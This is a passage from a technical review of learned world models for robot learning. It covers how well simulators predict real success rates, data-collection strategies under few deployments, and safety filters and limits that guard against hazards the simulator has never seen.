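Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on a two-armed robot in *WoVR+*, which extends WoVR with a simulator that predicts three camera views. They ran two policies for each of three tasks, each 120 times on the robot and 120 times in the simulator, starting each simulated run from the first images of a real one. Across the six task–policy pairs, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97 and a rank correlation of 0.94.

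With only six pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation would run from about 0.74 to 0.997 even if the pairs were independent. They are not, because each task appears twice, and differences in difficulty between tasks can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose two policies have real success rates of 22% and 28% on a hard task, 52% and 58% on a medium one, and 82% and 88% on an easy one. If the simulator swaps the two policies' success rates on every task, the correlation is still 0.97, but an engineer using the simulator to choose between them would pick the worse policy each time.

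The ranking correlation rules out that extreme case. With six pairs and no ties, 0.94 means that exactly two neighbours in the ranking are swapped, so the simulator put the two policies in the right order on at least two of the three tasks, which random guessing would also do half the time. A high correlation also does not mean that the simulated and real success rates agree, because a simulator that added 20 percentage points to every rate would have a correlation of 1. The result is good evidence that this simulator can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, or very good policies from very bad ones, but weak evidence that it can choose between two similar policies for the same task.

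Zhou and colleagues present the check as a step before reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether the agreement holds after a policy has trained in the simulator. Training raised the average success rate on the real robot from 39% to 56% over six tasks, with 20 trials per task before and after. The simulator was therefore accurate enough to improve the policy, but this result does not show that it could predict the new success rate.

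Simulated and real success rates agreed less closely on a longer task, packing a phone into a box, which took four stages and about 700 control steps. When the simulator generated the whole task from its first images, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. In replays, objects drifted or disappeared. The estimates stayed much closer to the real rates when the simulator started each stage from recorded images.

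Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on one stage at a time, which raised success on the whole task from 6 of 20 trials to 15 of 20. These short rollouts do not cause the edge-of-reach problem because the training method, GRPO, has no value function. GRPO compares the results of eight imagined rollouts from the same start and favours the actions in the better ones. However, the policy gets no credit in one stage for making the next one easier.

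### A test on trained policies

A decisive test would check whether an uncertainty estimate still works for policies trained against it. The team would fit several simulators to separate logs, each missing a known hazard such as the slick patch. It would then train policies with a penalty, a bonus or a safety check, and save copies from early and late in training. Before running a policy on the real system, the team would record a lower bound on its value and the steps with the highest predicted uncertainty. It would have to run every saved policy, because testing only those that look promising in the simulator would hide cases where the simulator underestimates a policy's value.

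If 59 independently trained policies all did at least as well as their lower bounds, the team could be 95% confident that the bounds fail for fewer than 5% of such policies. At 120 runs per policy, as in the WoVR+ check, this takes 7,080 real runs. It would therefore be sensible to test first in a detailed hand-built simulator in place of the real system, then run a smaller test on hardware. The most important comparison is between policy copies saved early and late in training. If the bounds hold for the early copies but fail for the late ones, training is finding errors that the uncertainty estimate misses, and a larger penalty weight may only lead it to other errors of the same kind. If the bounds hold equally well for both, and the steps marked as uncertain include the hidden hazard, the team has good reason to rely on the estimate in the next deployment.

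## Which data are worth collecting, and in how few deployments?

An accurate uncertainty estimate shows where the simulator may be wrong, but many of the simulator's errors don't affect the task, so a robot guided by the estimate can still collect data that don't help. Each deployment also allows only a limited number of episodes. The engineer has to decide which data to collect in each deployment, and how often to stop, refit the simulator and deploy again.

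### Uncertainty along the best path

Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a room. The right-hand route is shorter, but there is a 50% chance that its floor is slippery, in which case the left-hand route is better. A stack of boxes stands in a far corner. All the models predict that a push would topple it, but their predictions are split evenly among eight directions of fall. Pushing the boxes would yield 3 bits of information, while one step onto the right-hand floor would yield 1 bit. A policy that maximises information about the whole system therefore pushes the boxes, although the result cannot change how the robot carries the tray.

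Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask how much a step would reveal about the optimal trajectory τ*, the path that the best policy would take in the real system. Their *acquisition function*, a formula that scores a data point before anyone collects it, is the expected information gain about that path:

EIG(s, a) = H(next state, given the data) − E[ H(next state, given the data and τ*) ]

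The first entropy is the total uncertainty about what action a does in state s. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew τ*, averaged over the paths that could be best. Information is symmetrical, so if knowing the best path would help predict the outcome of a step, observing that outcome helps predict the best path. Knowing the best path would not reduce the uncertainty about the boxes, so they score 3 − 3 = 0 bits. It would reveal whether the floor is slippery, so the floor scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

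To estimate the second entropy, a program can draw several models that fit the data, plan the best path in each one, and recompute its predictions as if it had observed that path.

The function needs a reward to define the best path, so unlike Plan2Explore, it can't be used to build a simulator for tasks that haven't been chosen yet. It also counts information about every detail of the path. If the robot's exact speed on the left-hand route is uncertain, measuring it gets a positive score even when no possible speed would change the choice of route.

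A robot also has to travel to an informative state, and it collects data all the way there and back. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (2022) therefore scores a set of points by their joint information gain. MAX instead adds up the gains of separate steps, which would give ten steps on the right-hand floor 10 bits. Their joint gain is 1 bit, because the first step settles whether the floor is slippery. More steps there would add nothing to the joint gain, so a planner that uses it favors collecting data elsewhere.

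### Choosing the recordings that the model predicts badly

An engineer can test some of these ideas without a deployment by choosing from existing recordings. Liu and colleagues did this in ConfAL-WM with 24,992 recordings of a simulated two-armed robot doing 50 tasks. They used 6,248 to train the confidence probe and a warm-up version of the video model, then chose 7,298 (40%) of another 18,244. They gave a larger share of the selection to tasks on which the probe was less confident, and chose recordings at random within each task. They then retrained the original video model on the selection.

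These are four of their nine measures, scaled so that 1 is the maximum:

| Training data | Image accuracy | Scene consistency | Physical plausibility | Robot's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up recordings | 0.645 | 0.905 | 0.554 | 0.144 |
| Random selection | 0.597 | 0.852 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| Largest true errors | 0.646 | 0.899 | 0.583 | 0.140 |
| Shares set by confidence | 0.675 | 0.920 | 0.592 | 0.165 |

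The confidence method's lead over random selection is hard to trust. A random draw from this pool gives every task about the same number of recordings, so the two methods differ only in how they divide the recordings among tasks. That difference alone probably wouldn't raise physical plausibility from 0.355 to 0.592. Random selection also did worse than the smaller warm-up set on six of the nine measures. Its figures come from a single run, which may have gone badly, while the confidence method's figures are averages over three runs.

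In single runs, selecting recordings by confidence, which only estimates the error, beat selecting those with the largest true errors on eight of nine measures. This is probably because the worst-predicted recordings resemble one another, while setting shares per task guarantees some variety. Averaging the risk over a whole recording also worked better on most measures than using only its worst parts. Both results favour spreading the data rather than taking the most extreme cases, though the first comparison changed both the signal and the selection rule.

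Liu and colleagues also compared confidence with five families of models that score robot videos for progress or success, and confidence did best on seven of the nine measures.

### Varied play on a real arm

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) considered using uncertainty to guide data collection on a real robot arm but decided against it. They agree that an ideal policy would seek out whatever most reduces the simulator's uncertainty. However, they found such a reward unstable when it came from a video model they kept updating. The frequent updates also took work, and a reward that drifts makes the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. They base this on practical experience, not a measured comparison.

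Their robot instead plays by attempting short tasks, such as sliding a carrot towards a container. A vision-language model proposes each task from a view of the table, and a second model, π0.5, turns the instruction into movements. The team deliberately varies the wording because unfamiliar verbs and object names make π0.5's behaviour less predictable. When an object drifts towards the edge of the arm's reach, the next instruction is to bring it back. With limits on each joint, the arm could run for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight.

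Yin and colleagues trained the same video simulator on different recordings and tested it on more than 500 clips of successes, missed grasps, slides, slips, deformations and collisions. The error below is a standard measure of how different two images look, averaged over the six kinds of event:

| Training data | Image error |
|---|---|
| 6 hours of human demonstrations | 0.090 |
| 6 hours of human play | 0.086 |
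| 6 hours of robot play | 0.079 |
| 30 hours of robot play | 0.075 |

Replacing demonstrations with the same amount of robot play reduced the error by 12%. Collecting five times as much play reduced it by only another 5%, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount. The simulator trained on robot play also predicted the real success rates of 18 policies fairly well (correlation 0.88). The one trained on human play predicted them worst, even though people were free to do whatever they liked with the objects. Yin and colleagues suspect that varied data can hurt when it doesn't resemble what policies do.

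All the alternatives in these tests were human recordings, so the results provide little evidence about uncertainty as a reward. Yin and colleagues note that their play contains a lot of repetition and suggest that future systems could prioritize uncertain interactions. Their objection also applies mainly to continual learning. In a loop with few deployments, the simulator stays frozen while the robot runs, so the reward cannot drift, but a policy trained for a long time may exploit errors in the frozen uncertainty estimate.

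### Actions with visible effects

A simulator trained on expert demonstrations may learn to ignore the action. If the expert always pushes a block towards its target, the simulator can predict the next image just as well by assuming that the block moves towards the target. It may then show success whatever the policy does. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, trace this failure to a property of the data, the mutual information between action and next state:

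I(A; S′ | S) = H(action, given the state) − H(action, given the state and the next state)

It measures how much the outcome reveals about which action the robot took. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, it is 0. If the expert takes each of two actions half the time, with clearly different outcomes, it is 1 bit. With a split of 95% to 5%, it falls to 0.29 bits. Bateman and colleagues prove that this number limits how much knowing the action can improve a simulator's predictions on the same mix of states and actions, however large the network is. Collecting different data can raise the limit.

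Their method, AIM, rewards a step that raises this number:

reward = log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s) − log d(s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the existing data contain action a in state s, q(a | s, s′) is how probable that action is once the outcome is known, and d(s) is how common the state is. In the last example, the rare action earns log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, from the first two terms, while the common action earns 0.07. A rare action with no visible effect earns nothing from these terms, because the outcome does not help identify the action. Random static on a screen earns nothing from them for the same reason. But the last term is a bonus for unusual states, which static could earn if it keeps producing new images.

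AIM estimates these probabilities with neural networks and trains a policy only on the logged data, using a method that keeps its actions close to those in the log. Bateman and colleagues found that this constraint matters because the estimated reward was also high outside the arm's normal workspace. They argue that unconstrained exploration produces clusters of data that a simulator cannot connect to the rest.

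The main test was Push-T, a simulated task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Bateman and colleagues started with about 3,000 demonstrations and added 500 AIM episodes in five batches. On ten-step rollouts of an imitation policy, the new simulator showed the arm's tip as accurately as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations, which is the basis for the reported 85-fold reduction in data. When the test policy pushed the block away from the target, the new simulator nearly matched one trained on 19,000 demonstrations, a reduction of about fivefold.

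A stricter test used 33-step rollouts and counted the block as well as the arm's tip. The score is the share of their pixels that the simulator got right, taking the lower of the two at each step:

| Training data | Imitation policy | Imitation with errors | Pushing the block away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 demonstrations | 0.203 | 0.378 | 0.147 |
| The same plus 500 AIM episodes | 0.344 | 0.411 | 0.165 |
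| The same plus 500 recovery episodes | 0.215 | 0.406 | 0.169 |
| The same plus 500 seeking prediction error | 0.186 | 0.383 | 0.158 |
| The same plus 500 seeking distinct skills | 0.186 | 0.388 | 0.143 |
| 300,000 demonstrations | 0.224 | 0.432 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 recovery episodes only | 0.266 | 0.466 | 0.226 |

In a recovery episode, control alternates between the expert and a policy that moves at random, so the expert has to recover from odd positions. AIM's advantage is large for the imitation policy and small or absent in the other two columns, where the confidence intervals are about ±0.02 to ±0.03. In those columns, 3,000 recovery episodes with no AIM data did best. An engineer who still controls how people record the original log may therefore gain more by asking them to make some mistakes on purpose than by using a clever exploration policy afterwards.

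In a small grid world, random actions from random starting points produced better data than AIM, though they did much worse from a fixed start, which is what a real robot usually has. All the tests were simulated. Bateman and colleagues also trained only one simulator per data set, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

### Uncertainty and diversity side by side

None of these three robot studies compared ensemble disagreement with varied play. The closest comparison, in AIM's table, is between a policy that seeks prediction error and one that seeks distinct skills, and neither clearly beat the other.

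*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) provides a more useful comparison. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter version of the Dreamer 4 simulator on 200 simulated tasks, then adapted it to ten new ones with 50 episodes per task from each data source. The uncertainty-seeking source measured uncertainty without an ensemble. The simulator turns its compressed prediction into an image, compresses that image again and measures the difference between the two compressed versions. The difference tends to be larger when the prediction is unlike the training data. At each decision, the program simulated several possible action sequences, each 32 steps long, and carried out the one with the highest uncertainty.

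The accuracy figures below compare the simulator with a crude forecast that repeats the last image. The task score is for a planner that uses the simulator, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| New data | Accuracy gain (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Seeking uncertainty | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |

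Seeking uncertainty clearly worked better than random actions. Hansen and Wang describe its task score as about 90% of the score with expert or human data. Measured from the score without new data, however, it achieved 57% of the possible improvement. (The difference between 0.325 and 0.362 is also uncertain, since each score rests on three episodes per task.)

The uncertainty-seeking data led to slightly better predictions than the expert data but a lower task score. Hansen and Wang explain that a planner uses only a narrow part of the state space, so accuracy elsewhere helps it little. The tray-carrying robot has the same problem with the boxes. The result also fits what Chen and colleagues found, that a mixture of task reward and disagreement often works better than either alone. Human play data matched the expert data on task score and led to the best predictions, perhaps because people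 play with the parts of a scene that matter. Combining all the sources raised the task score to 0.390, but it also used more data.

The most uncertain samples are often useful, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the most useful, or how collecting them would compare with the kind of automatic play that Yin and colleagues use.

### Counting policy changes

Researchers usually count how many steps a reinforcement learning method needs in the real system. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposed also counting how many times the data-collecting policy changes between the initial random policy and one that can do the task, a measure it calls *deployment efficiency*. If a method collects B steps in each of I deployments, its sample efficiency depends on I × B and its deployment efficiency only on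 I. The number of deployments matters when each new policy needs a safety check or an approval, as in medicine.

The two counts can differ enormously. SAC, the soft actor-critic algorithm, changes its policy after every step, which amounts to between 100,000 and a million deployments on standard simulated robots. ME-TRPO, which trains in a learned simulator, changes its policy 100 to 300 times. Matsushima and colleagues designed BREMEN to manage with 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 steps each. It starts with a random policy and no log, and each round has five steps:

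1. Run the current policy in the real system and record the batch.
2. Fit an ensemble of models to all the data so far.
3. Train a new policy to imitate the behaviour in the latest batch.
4. Add random variation to its actions.
5. Improve it in imagined rollouts, with a randomly chosen model predicting each step, and limit how much each update can change it.

BREMEN has no penalty for uncertainty. It stays near the data because it starts from a policy that imitates the data and changes it in small steps. If each update is limited to an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of δ between the old and new action probabilities, it moves those probabilities by at most about √(δ/2) in total variation, so T updates move them by at most about T√(δ/2). With δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.07 per update and exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, after 15 updates. The bound explains why the method is cautious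 at first, but it gives no useful guarantee for a long training run.

On four simulated robots, BREMEN learned to run or hop in only a few deployments. SAC, ME-TRPO and two offline methods often made hardly any progress under the same limit. BREMEN even did better than ME-TRPO did with its usual number of deployments. But SAC without the limit needed far fewer steps than BREMEN, so an engineer who mainly wants to save robot time would still prefer to update often.

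### How few deployments are possible

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved how many deployments a learner can need in the worst case, however cleverly it chooses its policies. They consider systems whose rewards and next-state probabilities are linear functions of d features, with H steps per episode. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. If the learner can deploy only one deterministic policy at a time, some systems require at least

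constant × d H

deployments. If each deployment can use any policy, including a random mixture, and collects N episodes, the limit is

constant × H / log_d(N H).

For example, a robot might have to cross 20 rooms in a row, each with ten doors. One door leads to the next room and the other nine lead to identical dead ends. A deterministic policy always picks the same door in a given room, so repeating it within a deployment gives the same result. Each deployment except the last rules out one wrong door, so the robot needs 91 deployments on average and 181 in the worst case.

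A policy that picks doors at random tries all ten in one deployment. With 10,000 episodes per deployment, it will probably also find the right doors in the next two rooms, since three correct guesses in a row happen about once in a thousand attempts. It gets three or four rooms further each time, so it needs about six deployments. With 100 episodes per deployment, it needs about 12. A hundred times as much data only halves the number of deployments because the number of rooms gained in each one grows with the logarithm of N, the number of episodes per deployment. The robot cannot study a room before finding its door, so longer corridors require more deployments unless N grows exponentially with the corridor's length.

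The engineer can get the same gain without random actions by giving the robot ten deterministic policies, one for each door, and running each for a tenth of the episodes. This counts as one deployment because no policy depends on data from the others. It saves money when the cost comes from refitting the simulator, reopening a site or waiting for approval. But if someone has to check every policy before it runs, ten policies in one deployment may cost as much as ten deployments.

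The bounds assume that the learner starts with no data. If a log already covers the route through the first 15 rooms, only five remain to explore. But if the simulator is wrong about an early door, the robot can't rely on it for anything behind that door, and no amount of variety in the later rooms will help.

### Filling a batch

Few deployments change which data are worth collecting. Suppose the models disagree about ten places, and that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. At the most uncertain place, the variance between the models' predictions is 100 times the variance of the noise. At each of the other nine, it is 25 times. If the errors are Gaussian, n episodes at a place with ratio r yield ½ log₂(1 + n r) bits. With 100 episodes in total, the choices compare as follows:

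| Plan | Deployments | Information |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 episodes at the most uncertain place | 1 | 6.6 bits |
| Ten episodes at each place | 1 | 40.9 bits |
| Ten episodes at the most uncertain place, then refit and repeat | 10 | 40.9 bits |

In a single deployment of 100 episodes, a policy that seeks only the most uncertain place collects most of the useful data there in the first ten episodes, and the other 90 add little. One deployment that spreads its episodes over ten uncertain places can replace ten deployments that each target one, as long as the robot can already reach all ten. If some are behind doors it hasn't found yet, it still needs more than one deployment.

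AIM provides some evidence that a broad batch can be enough. In one version, Bateman and colleagues estimated the reward once and used it for all 500 episodes, instead of re-estimating it after every hundred. The resulting simulator scored 0.379 on the imitation policy, compared with 0.344 for the usual version, and it also scored slightly higher on the other two tests. A different training run might reverse this small difference, but there is no sign that re-estimating the reward four more times helped. AIM's reward is designed to spread the data, and a policy that sought only the highest uncertainty might have depended more on re-estimation.

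A batch should cover only the disagreements between models that affect the task, or the robot will spend its episodes on the boxes again. One way to do this is to draw, say, 20 models that fit the log, train a task policy in each and deploy all 20 policies for a few episodes each. The policies take different routes only where the models disagree about something that affects the best path, so the batch contains data about each of those routes. In the tray example, about half the policies would take the right-hand route and none would touch the boxes. This is a rough substitute for maximizing the joint information gain that doesn't need a formula for entropy.

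Such a batch still can't reveal an error shared by all 20 models that makes a good action look bad, so a few episodes should go to variations on the old controller's behaviour that are not the best choice under any model. The batch also sends the robot along routes that look good only because a model overestimates them. To deal with this, MUSBO, a method that Su, Lee and colleagues proposed in 2021 for learning with few deployments, seeks novel samples during a deployment but gives less weight to updates in regions with little data when it trains the next policy.

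The right batch size depends on how much the engineer already knows. ASID needed only one episode because its equations had few unknown parameters. A neural simulator fitted to a narrow log can be wrong in many more ways, and the engineer can't list them in advance. It would be sensible to keep at least one deployment in reserve, because the first batch may reveal a kind of error that none of the models predicted, and the engineer would need a later deployment to investigate it.

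## What limits harm when the simulator has never seen the hazard?

Logged data usually come from careful operation, so they contain few or no accidents. If an operator has an accident once in 1,000 episodes, a log of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of containing none. A policy that departs from the operator's routine may have accidents far more often, and the absence of accidents in the log is not evidence against this, because the log covers only the operator's behavior.

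The simulator is therefore least reliable where mistakes do the most harm. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a small simulated car has to keep out of two regions. The log had no data on entering one of them. When the imagined car drove into that region, the simulator's next images showed it in a safe place elsewhere. A policy trained on such images could learn that driving into the region is harmless.

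*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that a policy that explores by a consistent plan may do more harm than one that acts at random. If the final choice in the combination lock could break the robot, random actions would almost never reach it, while a trained exploration policy would reach it in every episode.

### Unknown and harmless, unknown and dangerous

Suppose a robot arm has never touched the cardboard box or the open tin of paint on its table, and the models disagree equally about where each would go if pushed. An uncertainty penalty steers the policy away from both objects, and an uncertainty bonus steers it toward both. Neither distinguishes the paint, which would do damage, from the box, which wouldn't, because disagreement measures only how much the predictions differ. ActSafe has a separate cost for damage, but it assumes that the engineer already knows this cost for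 every state and action.

Seo and colleagues ran into the problem in another test, where their car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a square. The car could do this safely by leaving the square, but the simulator was highly uncertain outside it, so their method would have treated leaving as a failure. They switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the square by hand, using the car's true position. This worked because they knew the unknown region was harmless, which they could not have learned from the log.

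A novelty bonus discourages harm only when the harmful outcome happens to be familiar. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that a curiosity-driven program in a video game learns to avoid dying only because dying sends it back to the start of the level, which it has already seen. Breaking a real robot arm for the first time would produce plenty of new data, so the bonus would reward it.

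The engineer has to learn from another source how accidents happen and which outcomes count as accidents, or limit the damage without knowing either.

### Exploring hazards in simulation first

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes exploring as much as possible in simulation, so that the policy learns about danger there and then explores more conservatively in the real world. The paper adds that some real exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly. It also describes the collection loop as an open research problem, namely how to update a policy safely between deployments when the simulated rollouts are imperfect.

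The proposal works best with a hand-built simulator, which can supply accidents the log lacks, as one supplied the falls in Li, Krause and Hutter's training data for ANYmal. But a hand-built simulator contains only the hazards its makers included. If nobody knows about the slick patch on the puck's table, a policy can practise on the simulated table for years without learning to avoid it. A simulator fitted to a log of careful operation may lack even well-known accidents.

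*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to learned simulators. It trains policies on imagined rollouts, using signals for task progress and safety, which avoids risky exploration on the real robot. These policies had the best average success rates in the paper's physical tests. But if an imagined rollout leaves out the accident, the safety signal computed from it will be wrong. *Absolutist AI* (2023) concludes that some risk of extremely harmful actions remains after deployment, however well a system trains in a sandbox.

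ActSafe comes closest to testing this proposal together with a search for uncertain states. It moves from one simulated environment to another, but the second contains no new kind of hazard.

### Asking people to judge imagined accidents

People can often recognise danger in a video without anyone having to cause it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used this in a method called ReQueST. It starts with a simulator fitted to recorded behaviour. A program then searches for imagined rollouts τ that would be useful to show to a person, by maximising

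J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the probability of the rollout according to the simulator, so a larger λ keeps the rollouts more realistic. J takes four forms in turn:

- disagreement among several models of the reward
- high predicted reward, which can expose errors that a policy would exploit
- low predicted reward, which adds examples of dangerous behaviour
- difference from the rollouts that the person has already judged.

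The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains the reward models on the labels. Labeling and retraining repeat until the person is satisfied with what the models have learned. The agent acts in the real environment only after that, and it plans there with the simulator and the learned reward.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square without entering a trap in the opposite corner. It started beside the goal during training and near the trap afterwards. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines used labels only from rollouts in the training environment, which rarely came near the trap. They recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

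This test was easy for the method because the state was just a position, and with λ = 0 the method could request labels for the trap without predicting how the agent would get there. The labels also came from a program that knew the right answers, not from a person. The result shows that labels on imagined states can replace visits to real ones, but not that a simulator can predict an accident. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that collecting the simulator's own training data, which they did with random actions, may involve unsafe states. They argue that this risk arises only once, while the simulator can be used for many later tasks.

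*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with real people, using a more complex simulation to stand in for the real system. The agent saw the world through a camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version it could fall off the edge of the arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours moving around, instructed to explore thoroughly and stay away from the edge. Rahtz and colleagues trained the simulator on recordings of this. For another ten hours, contractors watched imagined rollouts and drew a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. They gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge.

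The baseline was R2D2, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes by the contractors. That still means at least 45 falls by people who were trying to be careful, and each would have been an accident on a real site. The trained ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, while R2D2 collected all three. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell in about half of its episodes.

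In a second version, the distance between two blocks determined R2D2's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. R2D2 learned to push them apart and barely did its task. ReQueST's agent could collect apples because its reward came from the contractors' judgements. It touched the blocks more often than ReQueST's agent in the first version fell off the edge, because the smaller arenas left little room to avoid them.

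Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the simulator and collected new judgements. The finished agent was about as safe as before, so the simulator did not need data on falling. It only had to show the agent approaching the edge, which people could recognise as dangerous.

This depends on the hazard having visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation can go from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest recording similar accidents with plastic cups and hoping that the simulator generalises. The slick patch is harder still, because the simulator would show the puck stopping at about 50 cm, so the person would approve the push.

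The simulator must also stay accurate for a whole episode for people to check the final policy in it before deployment. Rahtz and colleagues say theirs did not. Apples appeared and disappeared, long rollouts could degrade into a jumble of colours, and if the blocks were missing from the first image, the simulator could generate them in arbitrary places. The team chose its reward model's settings by measuring how well the agent did in the "real" environment, which would not be possible where a failed trial causes harm.

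Both ReQueST studies searched for informative rollouts inside the learned simulator and used them to improve the reward model. Rahtz and colleagues searched only for rollouts with high or low predicted reward, while Reddy and colleagues also searched for ones where the reward was uncertain. Neither study had its agent seek out situations where the simulator was uncertain, and neither refitted the simulator to data collected after deployment.

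### Filters that override the policy

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safer one if necessary, so it can protect any policy, including one that a person controls by hand. Seo and colleagues built such a filter, UNISafe, from a learned simulator that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, z. A network trained on labelled failures gives each z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter combines it with uncertainty u:

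margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ (ε − u) }

Here κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. The margin is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the simulator's uncertainty exceeds ε. A separate ensemble of small networks estimates this uncertainty with an entropy formula similar to MAX's, which leaves out aleatoric noise.

Apart from a discount used in training, the value of a state is

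V(z) = min{ margin at z, highest V(next z) over all actions }.

V is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the margins along its best route are 0.8, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.6, V is −0.1. Unlike with MOPO's summed penalty, a single step above the uncertainty threshold is enough to make V negative. If the proposed action would bring V below a small safety limit, a fallback policy trained to maximise V takes over.

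Seo and colleagues set ε with *conformal prediction*, which chooses a threshold from recordings held out of training. They summarise each recording by a high quantile of its uncertainty, so that isolated spikes count for little. With 99 recordings and an accepted false-alarm rate of 5%, ε would be the 95th smallest of these summaries. A new recording of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding ε. This limits how often the filter flags familiar behaviour, but not how often it misses a hazard.

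In a test with the simulated car, where the log contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures, UNISafe correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%, so calibration mattered. A rival measure that checked only whether the predicted state seemed familiar identified 56%. A hallucinated state can look ordinary, as it did when the car reappeared in a safe place. However, treating the unknown as dangerous was the right rule in this test because the unsafe region was exactly the one without data.

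A more realistic simulated test had an arm pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The log included failures. These are the results over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not finished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
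| UNISafe with plain variance between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but the arm still failed in one in five attempts. The last version had slightly fewer failures because it intervened so often that the arm frequently ran out of time.

Seo and colleagues then used a real Franka arm to play Jenga, where the player removes a block from a tower without collapsing it. They trained the simulator on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. To test the UNISafe filter, they replayed the actions from 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with a filter that recognised only known failures. But because the actions were fixed, no policy had trained against the filter and learned to exploit its errors. The training recordings also included collapses, so the experiment tested unfamiliar ways to fail rather than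 a wholly unknown hazard.

UNISafe would still let the puck robot push with 5 N if all its models predicted that the puck would stop at 50 cm. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses some such cases by comparing predictions with the robot's observations as it runs. When the errors grow, its filter takes over earlier. This rescued an otherwise failed attempt on a real Franka arm. It helps only if the errors appear before the accident, and with the puck, the first clear sign would be the puck sliding past 50 cm.

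A filter also cannot distinguish states that the simulator's compression makes identical. Suppose the compressed image does not show whether a cup is full, and 30 of every 100 safe movements look the same as movements that would spill a full cup. A filter that blocks every known spill must then block those 30 as well. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proves that such a filter must block at least this overlapping share of safe movements. The calculation covers only the accidents in the data.

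Filters also conflict with deliberate exploration. An exploration policy seeks states where the models disagree, and UNISafe keeps the robot out of those states. The robot could spend a whole deployment at the edge of the permitted region, collecting data it already has. Safety filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, according to As and colleagues. Training the exploration policy with the filter already active might help, because the policy would learn to seek the most informative states below the filter's uncertainty threshold. Seo and colleagues leave using their uncertainty estimate as an exploration reward to future work.

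### Limits on the deployment itself

A raised rim around the puck's table would keep the puck from falling, whatever the five models predicted. The robot could then push with 8 N, the most informative choice, and find the slick patch without damage. The engineer would need to know only that the puck should not leave the table and that the rim is strong enough to stop it. If the puck hit the rim, the data would show that it reached the edge, but not how it would behave there without a rim.

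Limits on speed and force work in a similar way. An arm whose moving part has a mass of 5 kg has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but only 0.1 joules at 0.2 metres per second, so the slower arm is much less likely to damage what it hits. These limits don't protect against hazards that need little force, such as an open valve or the porcelain cup. They also keep fast movements out of the new data, so if the engineer later raises the speed limit, the simulator will again lack the accidents that happen only at high speed.

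*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a related approach, *bounded exploration*, in which the robot acts freely wherever even its worst action would do limited harm. For example, a drone can explore high above the ground, where a person or another policy would have time to rescue it. The paper also suggests allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, such as a dive that the policy could pull out of. But if a learned simulator has to predict whether the recovery will work, that prediction can also be wrong because the simulator has never seen the hazard. Some projects program the robot to avoid known disasters, for instance by making a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. According to the paper, this works only when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all.

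Human supervision works only if the supervisor notices the danger in time. ANYmal's controller sends 50 actions a second, so it sends 25 before a person who needs half a second can react. The supervisor also has to be paying attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Uber had an oversight function but rarely used it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board named the company's inadequate safety culture as the cause.

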